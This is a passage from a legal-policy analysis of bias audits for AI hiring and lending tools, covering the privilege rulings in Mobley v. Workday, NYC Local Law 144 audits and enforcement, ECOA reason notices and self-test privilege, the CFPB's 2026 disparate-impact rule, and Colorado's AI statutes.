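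Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A company can withhold a letter telling its lawyer about a chemical leak, but it must still answer questions about the leak. The plaintiffs argued that code written by data scientists is engineering work, and that tests of a product are facts about the product.

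Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains why they lost. A lawyer's instruction to run the tests would not have been enough to make the results privileged, but Workday's in-house counsel declared that its lawyers had also chosen the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that the company had never given the results to a regulator. Access was limited to people who needed the material for legal advice. Beeler drew on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 decision from Georgia, under which raw data is not privileged but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it may be, because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking.

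That reasoning is stronger for the selection of data than for the results. If a test found that older applicants passed at 70 percent of the rate of younger ones, the number would reveal far more about the software than about the lawyer. Beeler protected the tests even though, according to Favro in *AI Governance*, she accepted that they had some value as evidence, if not as the best evidence of disparate impact.

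The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing an outside auditor 2023 test data for Spotlight. Beeler rejected both arguments, holding that mentioning the tests' existence outside court did not waive the privilege. Workday might lose it by telling the court that its tests had found no bias, since a party generally can't rely on favorable conclusions while hiding the evidence behind them. On June 24 Lin upheld Beeler's ruling, calling it "well-reasoned," but the ruling does not bind other courts.

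### Why privilege can help testing, and whom it leaves out

The argument for this protection comes from the earlier example of a landlord that skipped an audit because a report of a flaw it couldn't fix would be evidence against it. If privilege keeps the report out of court, a known flaw creates roughly the same liability as an unknown one, and the audit becomes worthwhile again. The landlord can also audit areas where it expects to find problems.

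The privilege does not depend, however, on whether Workday fixed any problems its lawyers found. It also does not encourage the most credible kind of test, an outside audit that the vendor publishes. Such an audit would be more useful to customers but easier for a plaintiff to obtain. PYMNTS summarizes an analysis warning that a company could lose the privilege by delegating the tests to outside consultants, running them mainly for business purposes or disclosing them to third parties or regulators.

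Houston Harbaugh advises companies to keep privileged testing separate from testing for regulators. A vendor that does both could use private tests to find where its product does badly, then commission a public test where it expects to do well. Customers would see an accurate result without knowing how the vendor chose what to test. Laws that require audits, such as New York City's, limit this strategy, but only for what the audits measure. They also make it harder for a vendor to claim that routine tests are done only to get legal advice.

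Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers that buy the software should obtain the publisher's evidence and cannot rely on promotional literature instead. A fact sheet stating that the vendor tests for bias contains no results they can check, but the vendor may risk its privilege by disclosing more. CDF Labor Law recommends that employers negotiate for a right to see bias-test results, though a vendor that follows its own lawyers' advice has a reason to refuse.

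### Applicant data that each company says the other should provide

The privilege does not cover raw applicant data, so in principle the plaintiffs could compare the scores themselves without Workday's tests. But Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' data. Under federal rules a party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and in this court control means a legal right to get the material on demand. CDF Labor Law explains that Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their data and allows disclosure only in narrow circumstances. Customers could also ask a court to stop Workday from releasing it.

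The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution. Workday has more than 11,500 customers, so collecting the data from one employer at a time is slow and expensive even if every employer cooperates. These contract terms protect applicants' personal information, which is a good reason to have them. But they also mean that Workday, which could compare results across thousands of employers, doesn't have to supply the data for anyone else to do so.

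Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports, which count a company's employees by race, sex and type of job, along with records about its compliance as a federal contractor. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so these records may show whether it knew of possible disparities. But EEO-1 reports don't include ages or cover rejected applicants. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein report in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* that the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending the reports.

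By November, Workday was using the gaps in the evidence against the plaintiffs. It told Lin that their expert had not analyzed age, because the data obtained in discovery did not include it, and had given no opinion on causation. The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame, since the court had earlier criticized them for not pursuing discovery very energetically. But the plaintiffs have the burden at step one, and Workday can win there without showing what its own tests found. Data on customers' applicants could still change that. In June, Lin asked Workday for further argument on whether it "possesses" that data, which is a separate question from whether it has a legal right to demand the data.

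## New York City's required audits of hiring software

New York City makes some employers publish the kind of figures that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The duty falls on the employer, although the vendor often holds both the model and the data. But employers can't lawfully use a covered product without an audit, so the vendor has a commercial reason to arrange one.

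### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for hiring or promotion. A computer must have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights, so a checklist that a recruiter weighted by hand isn't covered. The law defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job, which seems to leave out tools that search for people to invite to apply.

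The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 40 percent and experience 20 percent. The employer needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. Moving one percentage point from the interview to the score would make an audit necessary, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit. The exemption is harder to claim at the first screening, which the law also covers, because the score may be the only criterion at that stage.

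### How the audit works

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit. DCWP's rule does not require the auditor to have a license or any particular training. In the rule's example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data it has collected from several employers.

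The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. In the city's example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48 percent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 percent), so the ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex with race and ethnicity.

Some of these groups are tiny. In the same example, the tool advances seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The auditor may exclude from the ratios any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the summary must still give that group's numbers and explain the exclusion.

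If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large disparity. For example, if two groups each have 100 applicants and 50 from each score above the median, the ratio of the shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 come from the first group, the second group's chance of an interview is one ninth of the first's.

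The audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from employers' real use of the tool. An employer may rely on pooled data from other employers only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the summary must explain why and say where the test data came from.

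Pooling employers' data makes small samples larger but can hide a problem at one company. Suppose ten employers each screen 100 applicants from each of two groups. Nine of them advance 50 from each group, while the tenth advances 50 from the first and 20 from the second. The pooled rates are 50 and 47 percent, for a ratio of 0.94. All ten employers can post that figure, although the tenth's own ratio is 0.40.

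The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and how many people the auditor left out because their group was unknown. It must also post the date it began using the tool. It may link to another site that has this information instead of posting it directly. The employer does not have to post the vendor's name, its own cutoff or evidence that the score predicts job performance.

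### Publishing a bad result

Local Law 144 sets no passing mark for the audit. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the law. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that DCWP's guidance does not require employers to act on the results.

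Local Law 144 preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission, so even an audit with good ratios gives no immunity from discrimination law. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not test for the age discrimination alleged in *Mobley*. It also does not assess whether the tool serves a business need or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

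A bad impact ratio can help a plaintiff with the first step of a disparate-impact case, at no cost to her. This gives the employer good reason to fix the tool or stop using it, but also a reason to reduce the score's official weight until the law no longer applies. Applicants can't see the weights, and recruiters may follow the score as closely as before.

### How many employers publish audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The search probably missed some notices, because employers may send them by mail or email.

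The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. An employer might use no such software, give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may treat groups about equally, but employers that expected worse figures may also have decided they didn't need an audit.

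Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and the interviews point to problems with the audits themselves. Auditors had trouble getting data, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law left important terms so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers largely settled their meaning among themselves.

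A vendor that controls the data can influence the published result without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing which customers' records to supply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law lets auditors exclude particular periods of historical data as long as they disclose the exclusion. An employer without access to the vendor's full records can't easily tell whether such choices made the tool look better.

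### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DCWP received only two complaints about these tools in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The city's telephone hotline was partly at fault. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

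Better call handling would help only applicants who suspect something is wrong. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) observes that the system often depends on employers to identify themselves as covered. If an employer wrongly decides it isn't covered and posts nothing, an applicant may never learn that software screened her.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public postings. These are not proven violations, but the difference suggests that DCWP's checks were superficial. Since every company in the sample had published something, the review can't show how many employers wrongly published nothing.

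DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so it will still mostly miss employers that disclose nothing.

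The fines are large enough to matter if DCWP imposes them. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, so a year could cost about $546,000. If the chance of paying that much were 1 percent, the expected cost would be under $5,500, and an employer worried about a lawsuit might well accept that rather than commission an audit.

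### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who took over as commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early actions over hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees, but none under Local Law 144. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. No penalty under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December.

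The audit requirement also appears unchanged. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. Levine's plan for AI, which The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* covered in October, relies heavily on enforcing existing laws. Enforcing Local Law 144 would require DCWP to look for employers that have posted nothing, which it declined to do when the Comptroller recommended it.

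### What more access would show

Local Law 144 sets out a calculation but mostly leaves open what access the auditor should have. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their company built to automate this routine calculation. They still found problems with the reliability of the data and with the ratios the law requires. Their company has an interest in broader audits, but an example can easily show the limits of a ratio.

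Suppose a résumé-screening tool advances women at 70 percent of the rate for men. An auditor who has only the outputs and each applicant's sex can calculate that ratio and test whether chance explains it. She can't tell which part of a résumé caused the gap or whether the men who applied were better qualified.

If she can submit invented résumés, she can change one detail at a time. She might find that an 18-month break in employment lowers the score sharply, and that more of the women than the men have such breaks. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this kind of access, called black-box access, because it lets them test a model without seeing its trade secrets. But the auditor has to think of the right detail, or combination of details, to change.

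Applicant data can show whether the penalty for career breaks is justified. With full applications and later performance reviews, the auditor could compare similarly qualified men and women and check whether employees who had taken breaks did worse at the job. The employer usually holds the reviews, so the vendor can't supply this evidence alone. Even the employer has no reviews for people it rejected, so if it hired hardly anyone with a career break, the auditor can learn little about how such people would have performed.

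To find out where the penalty came from, the auditor needs the model and its training records. The records might show that the developer trained the model on the choices of recruiters who disliked career breaks. She could then retrain it without career breaks as an input and check whether it predicts performance equally well with a smaller disparity. If it does, that would be evidence of a less discriminatory alternative, which a table of impact ratios can't provide. She could also check whether the employer still uses the version she tested. The city's rule requires a new audit every year but has no provision for updates to the model between audits.

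Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to a model's internals and development records permits much stronger tests. Even full access may not explain an individual score, and vendors worry, with some reason, that it could leak code and personal data.

Partial access may be enough for some purposes. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, the 2025 paper on disparate-impact cases, describes a way to use a small sample of the data and as few as seven small models to estimate whether a less discriminatory model exists. The method depends on mathematical assumptions about how accuracy and disparity change as models grow, although it still worked in simulations that partly violated them. A vendor could supply such a sample under a confidentiality agreement without handing over its model.

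### Should an audit protect the employer?

The best argument for a safe harbor is that New York now gives employers little reason to publish their audits. An employer that posts its ratios takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. If an audit brought protection from lawsuits, employers unsure whether the law covers them would want it to, and employers would probably publish many more audits.

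Audits done to earn a safe harbor would probably be shallow. In the pooled example, the tenth employer would gain immunity with a ratio of 0.94 while advancing the second group at 40 percent of the first group's rate. Employers would have no reason to pay for access to applicant data or training records if they could get the same protection with a spreadsheet. Vendors could keep their more thorough tests privileged, as Workday did. A safe harbor would also remove the threat of a discrimination suit, which is the main legal pressure on employers to fix anything, since the city doesn't require them to act on a bad result.

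A more demanding safe harbor could avoid some of this. It could protect an employer only against claims about the groups and the use that the audit covered. To qualify, the employer would need an audit based on data from its own applicants and would have to correct any problems the audit found. The auditor would need at least black-box access and enough applicant data to test whether the score predicts job performance. Small employers would struggle to meet these conditions because they have few applicants and little power over vendors. Rejected applicants would also need a right to sue the vendor.

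Legislatures can also reward testing without granting immunity. Colorado's 2024 statute would have presumed that compliant firms had used reasonable care. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, offers employers less. Washington Legal Foundation explains that an employer there can't defend itself by pointing to its use of an automated tool, but courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. A court could give real weight to a test on the employer's own applicants that led to a change in the software, and very little to a pooled ratio. This approach gives employers less certainty than a safe harbor. Connecticut also doesn't require an audit, so an employer that fears the result can still decline to run one.

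## Lending: the duty to give reasons and the protection of self-tests

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, entitles anyone refused credit to specific reasons, even if the lender bought its model from another company. Landlords and employers usually don't have to explain a refusal. ECOA also keeps some of a lender's own discrimination tests out of court. Together these rules should make it risky for a lender to know nothing about its model and safer to find out. In 2026, however, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave lenders less reason to test by removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements ECOA.

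### Reasons the lender has to get from its supplier

The duty to give reasons falls on the creditor, which the CFPB's Regulation B defines as a company that regularly takes part in credit decisions. A bank that buys its model is still a creditor, and the regulation makes no exception if the supplier won't explain the model. The developer can argue that it only supplies a score, so an applicant who gets a bad explanation will normally have a claim only against the bank. HUD's 2019 draft treated a landlord's lack of access as a ground for protection, but a lender has to solve that problem before it buys the model.

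The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she missed the passing score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and can't leave out any principal factor. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her, so "length of residence" is enough.

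Suppose a lender buys a system that adds up points for five factors and requires 200 to pass. An applicant gets 182.

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 70 | 72 | 88 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 44 | 50 |
| Age of oldest account | 22 | 34 | 37 |
| Recent applications for credit | 28 | 24 | 30 |
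| Time in current job | 32 | 28 | 30 |
| Total | 182 | 202 | 235 |

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of turning these points into reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants who narrowly passed, which are her card use (14 points short) and the age of her oldest account (12 short). It may instead compare her with all applicants, in which case the largest gaps are card use (20 short) and missed payments (18 short). Even in a system this simple, a lender that lists two reasons will include missed payments under the second method but not the first.

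A machine-learning model may have no points to compare, because the effect of each input depends on the others. Suppose such a model predicts a 13 percent risk of default for an applicant, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. The vendor's explanation software, which imitates the model with a simpler one, gives a plausible but misleading reason, "high card balances". Her balances are high, and high balances often precede default, but when the lender reruns her application with average balances, the predicted risk falls only to 12.6 percent. When the lender changes the college she attended instead, the risk falls to 8 percent, low enough for a loan. The software gave the wrong reason because the simpler model, which imitates the real one well for most applicants, did not do so for her.

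The lender needs only black-box access to run this check, but the check also has limits. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, changing one may have little effect because the model still has the other. Inputs can also lead to a denial only in combination. Another applicant might have a risk of 6 percent with neither of two features, 8 percent with either one and 13 percent with both. Removing either feature would get her the loan, so a notice that named only one would probably leave out a principal reason.

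### What became of the CFPB's circulars

The CFPB addressed these problems in two circulars, which it uses to tell enforcement agencies how it reads the law. In Circular 2022-03 (May 2022), it wrote that a lender could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by claiming that its model was too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to validate them. Validation may be impossible for some models, and a lender that took the warning seriously would not use them.

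Under Circular 2023-03, of September 2023, a lender could not simply tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. The same problem can arise upstream when a vendor translates hundreds of inputs into a few dozen familiar phrases.

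Neither circular has ever been binding. The CFPB has also moved away from such guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in a single notice in May 2025. But lenders' duties come from ECOA and Regulation B, so withdrawing a circular would not allow lenders to give vague reasons. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which strongly criticizes the 2026 changes, confirms that they left the section on notices unchanged.

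The duty to give reasons is the clearest legal demand for interpretability in US law on these decisions. It gives a lender good reason to choose a model it can explain, or to make its vendor prove that the explanations are accurate. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors in notices, such as those caused by a computer malfunction, only if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A lender that never checked the reasons its vendor supplied would struggle to use that excuse.

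The duty to give reasons is weaker in practice because an applicant has no way of knowing when a plausible reason is wrong.

### Regulation B's test for a scoring system

Regulation B also has a test for models themselves. To count as an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" system, a scoring system must meet four conditions:

1. Its data come from comparing creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
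2. Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in the legitimate business interests of the lender using it.
3. Its developers built and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
4. Someone revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep it predictive.

A lender may obtain such a system from another company, but it must validate the system on its own data once it has enough lending experience to do so. A car lender might buy a national score and, three years later, compare default rates across score bands. If its high-scoring borrowers default as often as its low-scoring ones, the system no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it works well elsewhere. Like the Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests, Regulation B lets a company use a supplier's work but not rely on the supplier's reputation.

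A lender whose system passes the test may use age as a predictive factor, as long as the system does not count age against applicants who are 62 or older. ECOA otherwise prohibits lenders from refusing credit to an adult because of age. A lender may still use a system that fails the test, but it can then consider age only in narrower ways.

Meeting the test does not give a lender a general safe harbor, because all four conditions concern prediction. None requires the lender to compare approval rates between groups, look for a less discriminatory alternative or explain an individual score. Until July 2026 the commentary stated that neutral factors in a qualifying system could still be challenged for disparate impact. The CFPB deleted that sentence but did not make the definition a defense. A lender with a fully validated score still has to give reasons and is liable for intentional discrimination.

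### Which tests the privilege protects

Lenders, like landlords, may skip an audit because the report could become evidence. Congress addressed this problem in 1996 by creating a privilege for lenders' self-tests. If a test qualifies, neither applicants nor agencies can obtain or use its results in a case or investigation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Fair Housing Act has a similar privilege for mortgages and other housing-related loans.

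To qualify, a test must be voluntary and done specifically to check the lender's compliance with ECOA. It must also create information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records. In the standard example, two fictitious applicants with similar finances but of different races visit a branch so the lender can see how the staff treat them, which no loan file would show.

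Most model audits start with existing loan files. A lender that takes last year's applications, estimates each applicant's race from her name and address, and compares approval rates has only rearranged information it already had. Under the commentary, statistical analysis of such files is not privileged. The table applies these rules to the main ways of testing a model. The second and fourth answers are inferences from the definition.

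| Test | Is it privileged? |
|---|---|
| Fictitious applicants approach loan officers | Yes |
| The lender runs invented applications through its model | Probably |
| The lender compares approval rates in its loan files | No |
| The lender retrains the model on past loans to find a fairer one | Probably not |
| The lender carries out an audit that the law requires | No |

The privilege therefore covers a test of whether changing one detail changes a score, but not the comparison that would reveal a disparity among real applicants. Regulation B softens this limit slightly. It generally forbids lenders to ask about race outside mortgage lending, but allows them to ask in order to conduct a qualifying self-test. A study based on the answers would contain new information, so it would have a better claim to the privilege.

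If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege. It has to identify the likely cause and extent of the violation and take steps reasonably likely to fix the cause and its effects. Those steps can include compensating applicants whom the test identified as likely victims. The lender does not have to admit a violation. This rule serves the public much better than the attorney-client privilege in *Mobley*, which protected Workday's tests whether or not the company fixed anything.

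The lender can lose the privilege by disclosing any part of the results to an applicant, an agency or the public, by citing the results in its own defense, or by failing to produce the records needed to decide whether the privilege applies. A court that has found a violation can use the results to set the penalty or remedy. The privilege does not cover the test's existence, method, scope or dates, so a plaintiff can learn that a lender ran a test without learning the results.

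The privilege probably does little for developers. It covers a test that a lender runs or authorizes an independent third party to run, and a developer that tests its own product for all its customers is normally neither the lender nor an authorized third party. So the developer, which can often test most cheaply, normally gets no protection, while a lender gets protection mostly for tests that reveal less about its model. To encourage audits, a legislature could keep the corrective-action condition but extend the privilege to loan-file analysis and to developers. The underlying files should stay available so that applicants could still do the analysis themselves.

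### Massachusetts and Earnest

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. One model used the cohort default rate of the applicant's college, which measures how often its former students default on their loans. According to Campbell, this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. Earnest also automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. Campbell also faulted the reasons Earnest gave applicants for rejecting them.

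Earnest did not admit wrongdoing. Besides paying, it agreed to adopt written policies for its models, assess the models' risks, test them regularly for unlawful disparities and report to the attorney general.

A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that her college's default rate lowered her score, but that reason would not reveal the disparity. Two graduates with the same income and payment record could get different terms because their former classmates had different records. To justify the different terms, a lender would need to show that the college's rate predicts default better than the applicant's own finances do alone.

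The settlement has limited value as precedent because no court ruled on the allegations. The allegations also concerned a lender's failure to test its models and did not address lenders that reasonably rely on a vendor. But Campbell invoked state consumer-protection law as well as ECOA, so the 2026 federal rule would weaken only part of a similar case today.

### The 2026 rule

For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", its term for disparate impact, to apply to credit decisions. A final rule effective July 21, 2026 replaced that statement with one saying that ECOA provides no such test. A neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic can still violate ECOA, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor a group.

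CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) relies mainly on ECOA's wording. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but ECOA forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The original regulation relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, including one that named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers such reports too weak a basis for liability that the text does not mention. It also fears that lenders will take race into account to avoid disparities, and that disparate impact liability burdens developers and users of AI.

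The textual argument has a serious weakness. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court also allowed disparate impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans and has no such "otherwise" phrase. The CFPB answers that this section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate impact liability, and that ECOA has nothing similar. The distinction is fair, but the Court explained its reasoning so briefly that it is unclear how much the exemption mattered.

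Opponents also point out that ECOA requires courts to consider the extent to which a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the clause may refer to degrees of intent. A simpler reply is that a lender can unintentionally send a late or incomplete notice, so the clause makes sense with or without disparate impact.

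The rule's effect on testing is easier to predict. The CFPB expects lenders to save time and money they now spend testing and auditing models for disparate impact and evaluating alternatives. It had no data to estimate the savings and acknowledged that other laws would limit them. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, reasoning that adequate guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A cautious lender may therefore worry that such a test will look like evidence of intentional discrimination.

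A developer's secrecy may also help a lender more than before, because a lender that doesn't know why its vendor chose an input can more easily deny that it intended to discriminate. The new commentary does not cover the case in which the vendor designed a proxy on purpose and the lender used it innocently.

### What a rejected borrower can still argue

Disparate impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act for mortgages and other home-related loans. For car loans, credit cards and student loans, borrowers now depend mostly on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law still covers disparate impact.

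A borrower can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA, since *Loper Bright* leaves the meaning of statutes to judges. But ECOA protects acts done in good faith in conformity with an official CFPB rule or interpretation, even if a court later invalidates it. A lender could argue that this safe harbor covers its use of a neutral model while the 2026 rule is in force. The borrower would reply that the rule doesn't approve any particular model. If the lender's argument succeeded, the lender would be immune from disparate impact claims under ECOA for that period, even if it had tested nothing.

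The rule may also weaken the self-test privilege. The privilege covers tests of compliance with ECOA, and if ECOA does not prohibit disparate impact, a test for it may no longer qualify. The ECOA privilege also does not apply in a case brought only under state law. A lender with car loans in New Jersey may therefore still have reason to look for disparities but less protection for what it finds.

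### The lawsuits and the testing firms' claims

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies that sell fair-lending tests, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts ECOA and rests on an inadequate cost-benefit analysis, and that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, held the post unlawfully.

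The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog. The blog's analysis of the complaint predicts that the lower courts will accept disparate impact claims under ECOA if they reach the question, but that the plaintiffs will have difficulty at the Supreme Court. A court could strike down the rule because the CFPB followed the wrong procedure, without deciding what ECOA means.

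The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second challenge in Boston on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for one of the organizations representing them. No court appears to have ruled on the rule's validity by early December.

The first complaint contains rare claims about how the market for audits changes when liability shrinks. BLDS, founded in 2011, analyzes lenders' models and policies for disparities and looks for alternatives that still meet the lender's needs. It alleges that clients have cut spending on its services and that others are likely to follow. SolasAI, founded in 2021, licenses software that identifies which factors drive a disparity and suggests changes to the model. It alleges that clients cut spending, that prospective customers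 paused contract talks in anticipation of the final rule, and that it had to delay raising capital for its disparate-impact product.

These are allegations by interested parties. Both companies earn money from the testing that the old rule encouraged, and both need to show an injury to sue. The National Fair Housing Alliance complaint names no clients in these passages and gives no figures for lost revenue, so the decline could be small. Some of it could also have other causes. The president had ordered agencies to deprioritize disparate impact a year earlier, and lenders may have moved testing in-house.

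Still, the allegations fit the CFPB's prediction that lenders would spend less on testing, though the two sides disagree about whether that is desirable. The National Fair Housing Alliance similarly alleges that the rule removes the main incentive for lenders and developers to use FairLens, its platform for testing models. A company that wants to protect a proprietary model can test a stand-in that behaves much the same way, so trade secrecy need not prevent an audit.

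## Colorado's two AI statutes, 2024 and 2026

Colorado has passed two statutes that divide responsibility between the company that builds a model and the company that deploys it in hiring, housing, lending and several other fields. The 2024 statute, SB 24-205, required both companies to look for discrimination and document what they found. Its replacement, SB 26-189, drops most of those requirements and sets rules for sharing liability when the use of a model results in discrimination. Neither statute lets a deployer avoid discrimination claims by showing that it relied on its vendor.

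### Reasonable care under the 2024 statute

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made an important decision about someone or was a substantial factor in one. Discrimination included unlawful disparate impact, but using a system solely to test it for bias did not count. The duty covered risks that a company knew about or could reasonably foresee. Only the developer's duty was limited to the system's intended and contracted uses.

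A developer had to give its customers a summary of the training data and describe the system's foreseeable uses and known or foreseeable limitations. It also had to explain how it had evaluated the system for discrimination before selling it, so a developer that had never compared results across groups would have had to admit this or leave an obvious gap. If a developer later found that its system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

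A deployer had to run a risk-management program and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial change to the system. The assessment had to analyze foreseeable risks of discrimination, but only as far as the deployer reasonably knew about them or could get the information. The deployer also had to review each system every year to make sure it was not discriminating, which an employer can hardly do without checking which applicants the system passed. If the deployer discovered discrimination, it too had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days. Anyone it turned down was entitled to the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. The statute would have given job and housing applicants an explanation similar to the one lending law gives borrowers.

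Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program, the assessment and the annual review if they met certain conditions, including using the system as the developer intended and not training it on their own data. They had to give applicants any impact assessment the developer had supplied, but if there was none, they apparently had nothing to pass on. They still owed reasonable care, but this exemption was the closest the statute came to letting a deployer rely on its vendor.

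### What compliance would have earned

Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 statute. In an enforcement action, a company that had complied with the statute and any rules the attorney general added got a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. The presumption did not apply when a rejected applicant sued under ordinary discrimination law, so it was a much narrower protection than HUD's 2019 defense for landlords.

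The trade-secret exception could have further weakened the presumption as an incentive to test. Developers did not have to disclose trade secrets to their customers, or even tell them that something was missing. A vendor that treated its test results for men and women as a trade secret would still have complied and received the presumption. An employer using the vendor's system would have written its impact assessment without the results, because they were not available to it, and received the presumption too. The annual review was the main safeguard against this, since an employer could carry it out with its own records.

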